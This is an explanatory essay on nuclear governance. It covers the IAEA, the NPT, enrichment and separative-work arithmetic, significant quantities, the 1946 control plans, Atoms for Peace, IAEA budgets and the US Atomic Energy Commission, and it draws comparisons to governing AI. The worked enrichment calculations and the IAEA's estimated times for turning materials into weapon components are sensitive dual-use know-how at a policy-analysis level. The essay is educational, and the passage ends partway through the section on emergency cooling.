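# Security, Peaceful Use and Nonproliferation: Conflicting Aims in Nuclear Governance and Their Lessons for Dual-Use Technology

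## The three aims and the nuclear fuel cycle

Nuclear governance is the body of treaties, agencies, national laws and export rules through which states manage nuclear technology. It exists because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial civil uses and dangerous or military ones. The same elements, uranium and plutonium, are used in power stations and bombs. The two main institutions are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and verify that it stays peaceful, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. People who write rules for newer dual-use technologies, including advanced AI, often consult this record of about eighty years.

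The rules serve three aims. Promotion is the aim of spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A government that pursues it trains foreign scientists, licenses sales of reactors and fuel, and pays for equipment in poorer countries. Nonproliferation is the aim of stopping more states from getting nuclear weapons. For most governments that means giving up the bomb and letting foreign inspectors check; for exporters it means refusing some sales and attaching conditions to others. Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage, mainly by thieves, terrorists or insiders. It takes guards, vetted staff, criminal laws against smuggling, and a plan for the day something goes missing. (It is a narrower thing than national security.)

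Much of the time the aims get along. In a speech marking fifty years of President Eisenhower's proposal to share civil nuclear technology, the IAEA's *Atoms for Peace*, an agency official described how technicians used radiation to sterilise insects and so rid Zanzibar of the tsetse fly, and how plant breeders had used it to produce more than 2,000 crop varieties. Nobody gets closer to a bomb that way. The trouble is confined to a fairly small part of the technology, but there each aim can collide with each of the others:

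- Promotion and nonproliferation collide over enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A country that wants to make its own reactor fuel usually needs such a plant, and the plant can also make bomb material.
- Promotion and security collide over research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235. Scientists value the fuel, and so would a thief. Belgium, according to Hiroshima for Peace, has promised to keep reducing its civil use "when technically and economically feasible", a condition that leaves room for the research to come first.
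- Nonproliferation and security collide over information. A state has to give inspectors the layout of each nuclear facility and the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. A saboteur would like the same file.

### From mine to used fuel

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, but only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most reactors need a higher concentration of it than natural uranium contains.

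Mills turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Conversion plants turn the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which can be handled as a gas, and enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235. Today they mostly use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes by their tiny difference in mass. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them together. The light-water reactors that dominate nuclear power use fuel enriched to around 5 percent, and some advanced designs work best close to 20 percent. Canada's CANDU reactors are the main exception to the need for enriched fuel, because they use heavy water and run on natural uranium. Fabrication plants convert the enriched gas to a solid oxide and build it into fuel assemblies.

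Inside the reactor, uranium-235 splits and releases energy. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Part of that plutonium also splits, and the rest comes out in the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive fission products. The operator can store the used fuel or send it for reprocessing, which separates the plutonium and uranium from the other material. Fabrication plants can then use the plutonium to make new reactor fuel.

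Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps in the fuel cycle that can also yield bomb material. An enrichment plant that makes 5 percent uranium can go on to make 90 percent uranium. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium needs no enrichment. Mines, conversion plants and fuel factories cannot enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and a reactor makes plutonium but leaves it in the used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are also harder to inspect than reactors. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, but they have to measure the loose gas, liquid or powder at the other two.

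A country can have nuclear power without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, because it can buy enriched fuel and store it after use. A supplier can therefore offer reactors but withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants. Whether that is fair is central to the later dispute with Iran over enrichment rights.

### How much of the work is already done

The level of enrichment is a poor measure of how far a uranium stockpile is from weapons use, because enriching uranium to 5 percent takes most of the effort needed to reach 90 percent.

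Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in a mass F of feed with uranium-235 fraction xf. It splits the feed into a mass P of product at fraction xp and a mass W of depleted waste, the "tails", at fraction xw. No uranium disappears, so two balances hold:

F = P + W

F·xf = P·xp + W·xw

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

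V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore adds the sorting in the two outgoing streams and subtracts the sorting already in the feed. Separative work is a useful measure because the energy and capital that an ideal plant needs are both proportional to it, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains.

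Producing 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.7 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes F = (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.007 − 0.003) = 224.25 kg of feed and leaves W = 223.25 kg of tails. The value function V is 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8855 for the feed, so the separative work is 194.6 SWU.

Now let the plant stop halfway, at 5 percent. The same formula gives 7.29 SWU for each kilogram at that level. Going on to 90 percent takes 0.897/0.047 = 19.1 kg of the 5 percent material per kilogram of final product. So 19.1 × 7.29, or 139, of the 194.6 units already lie in the past. The other levels work the same way:

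| Enrichment level | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU per kilogram at this level | SWU already spent | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (natural) | 224 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.1 | 7.29 | 139 | 71.5% |
| 20% | 4.55 | 38.7 | 176 | 90.5% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 126.5 | 190 | 97.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 194.6 | 194.6 | 100% |

The second column shows the reason for this result. Enriching uranium to weapons level mostly means removing uranium-238, and by 5 percent the plant has already discarded 205 of the 224 kilograms it started with, so every later stage handles far less material. Centrifuges that needed 100 days for the whole job would need about 28 days starting from 5 percent uranium, 9 or 10 days from 20 percent, and a little over 2 days from 60 percent. Those are ideal figures, and a real plant would lose time rearranging its machines.

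The shares depend somewhat on the assumptions, but not enough to change the overall result much. With tails at 0.2 percent, the first share becomes 73 percent. The physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) calculates that 71 percent of the work is done at 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 60 percent, for a target of 93 percent. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts reactor-grade uranium at about two-thirds of the way to weapons grade, which matches the formula's result for fuel at 4 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts 20 percent uranium at about 90 percent of the effort.

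The IAEA's rules separate low from highly enriched uranium at 20 percent, which is roughly where an explosive becomes possible in theory, though, as Holdren notes, hardly in practice. The threshold does not reflect how much work remains to reach weapons-grade uranium. A state can stay just below 20 percent, having done nine-tenths of that work, and its uranium still counts as "low-enriched".

### Significant quantities

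IAEA inspectors plan their work around a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the amount that would end up in a device.

| Material | One significant quantity |
| --- | --- |
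| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (which reactors can make from thorium) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

One significant quantity of uranium-235, 25 kg, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year. A plant just big enough to supply that reactor could therefore produce about 27 significant quantities a year if its owner reconfigured it to do so. Because civil fuel takes far more enrichment than bombs do, even a plant too small to be useful to a power company can be a proliferation concern.

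The IAEA estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn different nuclear materials into metal bomb components. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds of either, such as oxides, one to three months for material still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Reprocessing therefore cuts the warning time for plutonium from months to weeks, so inspectors have to check separated plutonium more often than used fuel.

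Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common description of the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy, starting from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore regards the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change a political fight among its members. The threshold therefore depends partly on technical judgement and partly on the budget. If a state could divert enough for a weapon while staying under the threshold, the verification system arguably has a gap. Closing it would cost money that many member states would rather spend on technical cooperation, the IAEA's programme of equipment, training and expert help.

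### The basic texts

Article II of the IAEA's Statute first directs the agency "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. It then requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that help it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. The agency's dual role dates back to the failed control plan of 1946. The second duty covers only help that passes through the agency. Under Article III, the IAEA can apply safeguards to a state's other activities only when that state, or the parties to a deal, request them.

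The NPT closed much of that gap. It divides the world into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and everyone else. The first group is the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. In plain words, the main articles come to this:

- Under Article II, the non-weapon states promise not to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, not to acquire them or control over them from anyone, and not to seek or accept help in making them.
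- Under Article III, the same states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. All parties promise not to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce bomb-usable material, to a non-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Paragraph 3 adds that inspectors must work in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development.
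- Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "in conformity with Articles I and II". They also undertake to help bring about the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with the needs of developing areas in mind.
- Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general disarmament.

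Much depends on what the drafters of the NPT left out. Article II bans nuclear explosives but not every military use, so it does not cover reactor fuel for a naval submarine. The IAEA Statute's phrase "any military purpose" is broader. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. A government that wants a centrifuge plant can cite the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy, while a government that fears the plant can cite the condition attached to that right, and the treaty's text does not settle the dispute. Article VI is strictly a promise to negotiate on disarmament, and it sets no deadline.

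Promotion and nonproliferation are therefore two sides of a trade within the same treaty. The IAEA official who spoke on the fiftieth anniversary described the agency's daily politics as a similar trade. Most member states are developing countries, whose clear priority is access to civil technology. They accept inspections, and in return the richer minority, which cares more about inspections, supports the aid. Munir Ahmad Khan, a former chairman of the agency's board, said, "The Agency cannot live on safeguards alone."

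This trade does not cover security, since none of the articles above obliges a state to guard its material against theft. The closest provision in the Statute is Article IX, which requires the agency to protect material in its own possession from theft, sabotage and forcible seizure.

### Safeguards, security and safety

The three terms are similar, but they refer to different jobs. The jobs differ mostly in what each is meant to prevent, which determines who does them.

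Nuclear safety is protection against radiation, above all from accidents. The IAEA's fundamental safety principles place the prime responsibility on the licensee, the organisation that runs the plant, which cannot delegate it. The government must pass the laws and set up a regulator independent of the licensee. The IAEA writes standards and sends reviewers on request, but it can only recommend, advise and assist beyond its own operations, as it acknowledged in a 1998 speech.

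Nuclear security deals with people who mean harm. The IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013) states that responsibility for it "rests entirely with the State". The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, uses the same wording. States guard this responsibility closely because it involves their police, intelligence services and sometimes armed forces. But stolen material can cross borders, and the IAEA concedes that a number of states have not joined the relevant agreements or have not put them into effect, leaving gaps that terrorists or criminals can exploit.

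Safety and security overlap, since a locked door or a thick wall can serve both. The two can also conflict, as when a plant needs many exits for emergencies but few entrances so that guards can control access. This is why the IAEA warns, in its guidance on both subjects, against letting either compromise the other.

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to verify that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The possible wrongdoer is the state itself, which keeps the accounts and declares its material. The IAEA then checks the declaration independently. The same government is responsible for security and subject to inspection under safeguards, often in the same building and with the same staff. The usual compromise is managed access, the IAEA's term for letting inspectors in while allowing the state to shield certain sensitive information.

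Safeguards coverage is uneven, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports three kinds of arrangement. Non-weapon states in the NPT have agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities. The five recognised weapon states volunteer selected facilities for safeguards. Even under the fullest agreement, the IAEA gives what it described in 1998 as a "negative" assurance, meaning that inspectors have seen no diversion and so have no reason to reject the state's account. For decades that assurance covered little beyond what the state had chosen to declare. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 exposed this weakness and led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

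## From the 1946 control plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had promised, with Britain and Canada, to seek international control of them. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. They started far apart but reached agreement after touring the bomb plants and arguing for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that a single international body should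 own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first considered a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to detect violations, but unanimously rejected it after studying it in some detail. They observed that peaceful and military programmes are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If each country runs its own mines, reactors and enrichment plants under a promise to use them peacefully, inspectors have to judge what the owner is really doing at every stage from ore to weapon.

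Some of the objections were practical. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant then running at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that anyone good enough for the job would want it, since it was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. They also expected a pure police force to fall behind the engineers it policed, because inspectors could not search intelligently for a type of factory they had never heard of.

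The political objections mattered more. Foreign officials questioning a country's citizens would publicly challenge its good faith every day. Sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and each incident would become a diplomatic quarrel. Inspection would also increase the fear it was meant to calm, since a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty.

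Some of this now looks too pessimistic. Inspectors have worked in enrichment plants for decades, in numbers far below 300, because cameras, seals and measuring instruments handle much of the monitoring. The worry about unknown factories was better founded, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 showed.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants proposed instead that nations give up the dangerous activities and keep the rest. They called an activity dangerous if it could solve, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations", one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, or making these into a weapon.

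| "Safe": open to nations, mostly under licence | "Dangerous": only for the international body |
| --- | --- |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Enrichment |
| Power reactors that burn "denatured" fuel (a marginal case) | Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
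| Research, except on explosives | Research on atomic explosives |

If only an international body may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, and other governments can react without waiting to see where the ore goes. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors would mostly look for activities that should not exist, which is much easier than working out the purpose of permitted ones. Finding a mine would tell them almost nothing if any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

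The 1946 control plan depended on a bottleneck, which was uranium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The weak spot in the "safe" column was denatured fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with something that spoiled it for bombs but left it good for reactors. The consultants conceded that a country could remove the additive with a complex plant and skilled people, and guessed that the fuel of one power reactor might yield a small number of weapons after two or three years. The public asked questions at once. A State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, had called in the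 project's leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the early control plans for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that full denaturing is impossible, though experts believed in it at the time. The nearest thing today is low-enriched uranium, which offers little protection because most of the enrichment work is already done. Even in 1946 the consultants did not think that removing a denaturant would need a plant as big as those at Oak Ridge. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be that big, but added that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges have since made enrichment plants much smaller.

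### An international owner

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the activities classed as dangerous. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the dangerous reactors and separation plants, and lease denatured fuel to countries for their licensed reactors. Only the dangerous plants could make that fuel, and they would generate power in the process. The consultants expected this international monopoly to produce about half of the world's atomic power, with countries producing the rest.

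Barnard and colleagues proposed that the Authority promote atomic energy as well as police it, because they expected research and engineering to attract able staff and thought that only people who built reactors themselves would recognise a new way of cheating. The Authority would also study explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Its scientists could visit a university reactor as colleagues and inspect it while they were there.

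In case the plan collapsed, the consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, none would come out far ahead. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages. It would have to stop making bombs at some point, but Acheson's committee left the choice of date to the American government. The committee also estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Many other questions stayed open, including how to compensate countries for their mines and who would get the electricity.

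### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority but, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe, changed much of the rest. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing action on atomic matters. He returned mining and refining to private industry, which gave up part of the red-light idea because inspectors would again have to find out where a lawful mine's ore was going. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would do nothing comparable at that point.

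In his speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch presented all this as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Time's *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the hall, and delegates complaining in corners afterwards that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament before verification. Countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. Washington could not accept that order, and historians doubt that Moscow expected it to.

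The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were substantial, whatever the motives behind them. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the transition. Inspectors would also learn where Soviet facilities were, which would help anyone planning to attack them. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in reality.

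In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and that amounted to a veto.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe make of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Their account centers on a trade-off between transparency and security. Any monitoring open enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. The plan's stages raised a similar problem, because whichever side gave something up first would be exposed until the other followed, and only the United States had bombs.

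Washington and Moscow also had little interest in a deal. Many officials in Washington thought that their monopoly would last for years and win concessions in the meantime. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

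The veto, on which Baruch spent much of his effort, probably made no difference to the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with contemporary critics, including Acheson and Wallace, that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule could settle that. Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he left himself little room to retreat, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a more skilled negotiator would have succeeded. They think agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union.

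This is persuasive, but the evidence is limited. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and the episode is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. They therefore advise readers to give more weight to how people behaved during it than to how it ended.

For AI, the encouraging lesson is that radical ideas can become official policy very quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had formally proposed a way to give up its monopoly. But official support for the idea was weak. Byrnes began to favor cooperation only after he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets, and Baruch's team lost interest once a deal would have required real compromise. Secrecy also distorted the debate. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal, and scientists had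 limited success in persuading them otherwise. Yet even Groves, who was obsessed with secrecy, backed the publication of an official primer on the bomb project. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

During the American nuclear monopoly, some generals and newspaper columnists called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one.

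Zaidi and Dafoe list differences between nuclear weapons and AI, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies build AI, it is already spread through the economy, and the cost of entry is lower. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than they can verify what an AI developer is doing. A state with enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more of them, while nobody yet knows of a level of AI at which the advantage stops growing. No event comparable to Hiroshima has shown the public the danger of AI. More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew one another better than those of 1946 and had less opposed interests, though many people would now dispute this. The trade-off between transparency and security looks like the most transferable part of their analysis, because it should arise wherever a government cannot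 check a rival's systems without learning how they work.

### Atoms for Peace

For seven years nothing replaced the failed plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different plan, soon known as Atoms for Peace, to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would each give some uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

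Eisenhower had reversed the logic of 1946. Lilienthal's consultants wanted countries to give up the dangerous plants and receive the benefits from an international owner, whereas Eisenhower offered countries reactors, fuel and training for their own use if they let inspectors see what they did with them. The nuclear powers would keep their weapons and give only what they chose. Eisenhower presented this as a merit, because the work could start before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

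Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis on control plans since the 1940s, interprets the change as a retreat that officials made knowingly. To protect their sovereignty and their economies, governments settled for national programmes under international inspection, which the analysts of 1946 had emphatically rejected. They knew this system was weaker but thought it better than none. In Ozga's judgement, it proved weak in the ways the earlier analysts had predicted. Some governments compensated for these weaknesses with measures of their own, and later reforms brought back several of the 1946 principles. Ozga also grants the system's main advantage, that most countries would accept it. The IAEA has 180 members, while the Authority that Baruch proposed never had any.

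### Writing the Statute

The Soviet Union was slow to join in. Its diplomats first wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Molotov correctly objected that power reactors would add to the world's supply of bomb material. The United States began drafting with seven friendly countries and brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil in 1956. About eighty governments debated the text in New York that autumn and adopted the Statute in October. It took effect in July 1957.

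The fuel bank, which Eisenhower had hoped would draw material out of military stockpiles, shrank almost to nothing. The Statute allows members to supply as much material through the agency as they like but does not require them to supply any. Suppliers soon preferred to sell directly to their customers, since bilateral sales let them control the terms and keep the influence that came with them. Ozga argues that these deals undermined international control. They also put highly enriched uranium into research reactors around the world.

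Delegates fought harder over who would be inspected. Inspections would come with the agency's help, so countries that needed help would have to accept them, while countries that could make their own material would not. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, complained that this divided the world into two classes and put the burden on the countries without bombs. India resisted safeguards on natural uranium and, above all, a clause that gave the agency a say over what a country did with the plutonium from its reactors, including a right to take the surplus into storage. Bhabha, whose long-term plans for Indian electricity depended on plutonium, argued that states had a right to produce and keep the material their peaceful programmes needed. This claim reappeared a decade later in Article IV of the NPT. The Soviet Union backed India on several of these points.

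France and Switzerland brokered a compromise. Under Article XII, a country may keep the plutonium it needs for research and for its reactors, under continuing safeguards, and the agency may require it to deposit the rest. The agency has never regularly used this power, which is about all that survives of the 1946 plan for international ownership.

### Leadership and the movable line

The founders were concerned with more than risk. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that people who build rules for a technology are also claiming leadership in it. Eisenhower wanted to share civil technology and slow the spread of weapons. In Röhrlich's account, he also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate despite its dangers, shift public attention from its military to its peaceful uses, and shape the new world order. Röhrlich doubts the familiar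 story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop proliferation. Several of the people involved thought they could not prevent it, and it took more than a decade to create the first international authority.

The timing supports this reading. The United States was signing nuclear cooperation agreements with foreign governments by 1955, but the IAEA had no general inspection rules until 1961. Officials who cared about nonproliferation above all would have put the inspection rules in place first. Still, mixed motives do not make the nonproliferation aim a sham, and Röhrlich does not treat it as one.

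Röhrlich also disputes the claim that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which AI supposedly lacks. In most proliferation crises, governments disagreed about where the line was. The record since 1946 bears this out. Barnard and colleagues proposed taking enrichment, plutonium production and even uranium mining out of national hands. The Statute, and later the NPT, left all three to individual countries, subject to inspection. This was because governments had refused to give up enrichment, not because anyone had found it to be safer than it looked in 1946.

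Physics still limits where the line between safe and dangerous activities can be drawn. No delegation wanted to ban medical tracers, and the bargaining has always been about activities in between, with enrichment the hardest case. The consultants had warned that the line "will not stay fixed", but they expected a technically expert Authority to move it as the science changed. Instead, it was mostly diplomats who moved it, and in Röhrlich's account they settled on the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

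### One budget and one board

The IAEA kept the 1946 idea of combining the promotion of nuclear energy with its control, but without the international ownership that was supposed to make the combination work. A Board of Governors drawn from 35 member countries supervises both functions. The same diplomats approve aid projects, receive the inspectors' findings and recommend the budget. Because the budget needs a two-thirds majority, neither the countries that favor aid nor those that favor inspection can easily pass one alone. Some critics would split the two functions between separate agencies.

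*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives the operational regular budget for 2026 as €436.1 million, nearly all of it from compulsory dues. Voluntary contributions are additional. In the table, promotion covers the agency's programmes on nuclear power and science, nuclear techniques for development, and management of technical cooperation.

| Purpose, 2026 | Regular budget (€ million) | Share | All resources sought (€ million) | Share |
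| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | 127.4 | 29% | 278.7 | 37% |
| Verification | 171.4 | 39% | 223.7 | 29% |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 139.1 | 18% |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 117.3 | 15% |
| Total | 436.1 | | 758.9 | |

Verification is the largest item in the agency's compulsory budget, but promotion is the largest in the total, so supporters of either can cite an accurate figure. The total was not fully secured, because it includes €187.6 million of work for which the agency still had to find donors. It also includes €129.1 million for the technical cooperation programme, most of which depends on voluntary contributions.

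Developing countries object to that dependence. The Group of 77 (2026), their negotiating bloc, told the Board's budget committee in May that promotion, safety and safeguards deserve equal weight in the regular budget, and that money for technical cooperation is still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The target for voluntary payments to the technical cooperation fund in 2027 is €98 million. The European Union instead emphasized safeguards, arguing in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that they are a legal obligation and that the agency will probably need more money for them because the amount of material under inspection keeps growing.

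Neither side is getting what it wants. Members froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, dropping a 3.8 percent price adjustment in each year and leaving the agency €51.0 million short of its original proposal. When the committee met, some members also still owed €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

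Nuclear security fares worst. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget in 2026, under 2 percent of the total, and the agency has to raise another €43.0 million from donors to carry out its planned security work. The Europeans complained that nuclear security relies too heavily on voluntary money but accepted the budget. The Group of 77 does not name it among the agency's three pillars.

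## The US Atomic Energy Commission: promoter and regulator in one body

Three years before the IAEA opened, the United States made one agency responsible for both promoting and controlling nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and gave two new jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-member body that already ran the weapons programme. The AEC had to encourage private companies to build reactors, while also writing the safety rules and licensing the plants. Congress separated the two roles in 1974.

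Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the early rush to develop civil nuclear power more to the Cold War than to any need for electricity. American officials feared that the Soviet Union or even Britain would get ahead. Utilities were wary of the cost, and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC kept threatening to have the government build reactors itself. AEC officials therefore needed companies to volunteer to build them, and strict rules might deter those companies. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

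The first clash came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards ("safeguards" here means safety equipment), reported that they did not know enough to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit and refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

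Congressional staff then considered splitting the agency, but advised against it because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the advisory committee a legal footing in 1957, made its reports on licences public and required public hearings on reactor applications. Outsiders entered the dispute over emergency cooling through hearings.

### The emergency cooling hearings

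A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products in the fuel continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core cooling system must reflood the core within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. Engineers had long trusted the containment building to hold even a melted core. But by the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force accepted that molten fuel might escape. Public safety now depended mainly on the emergency cooling system, which the AEC had hardly tested.

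The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while their caseload grew by about 600 percent. Managers had moved safety research money to the breeder programme. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the AEC's critics, cites the journalist Robert Gillette's finding that $12 million of the safety funds voted for 1965 to 1968 was spent elsewhere or not spent at all.

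In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small tests. They heated a simulated core 9 inches long (a power reactor's is 144 inches), let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. But the AEC's computer programs had predicted that the coolant would reach the core, and the safety case for real plants relied on programs of the same kind.

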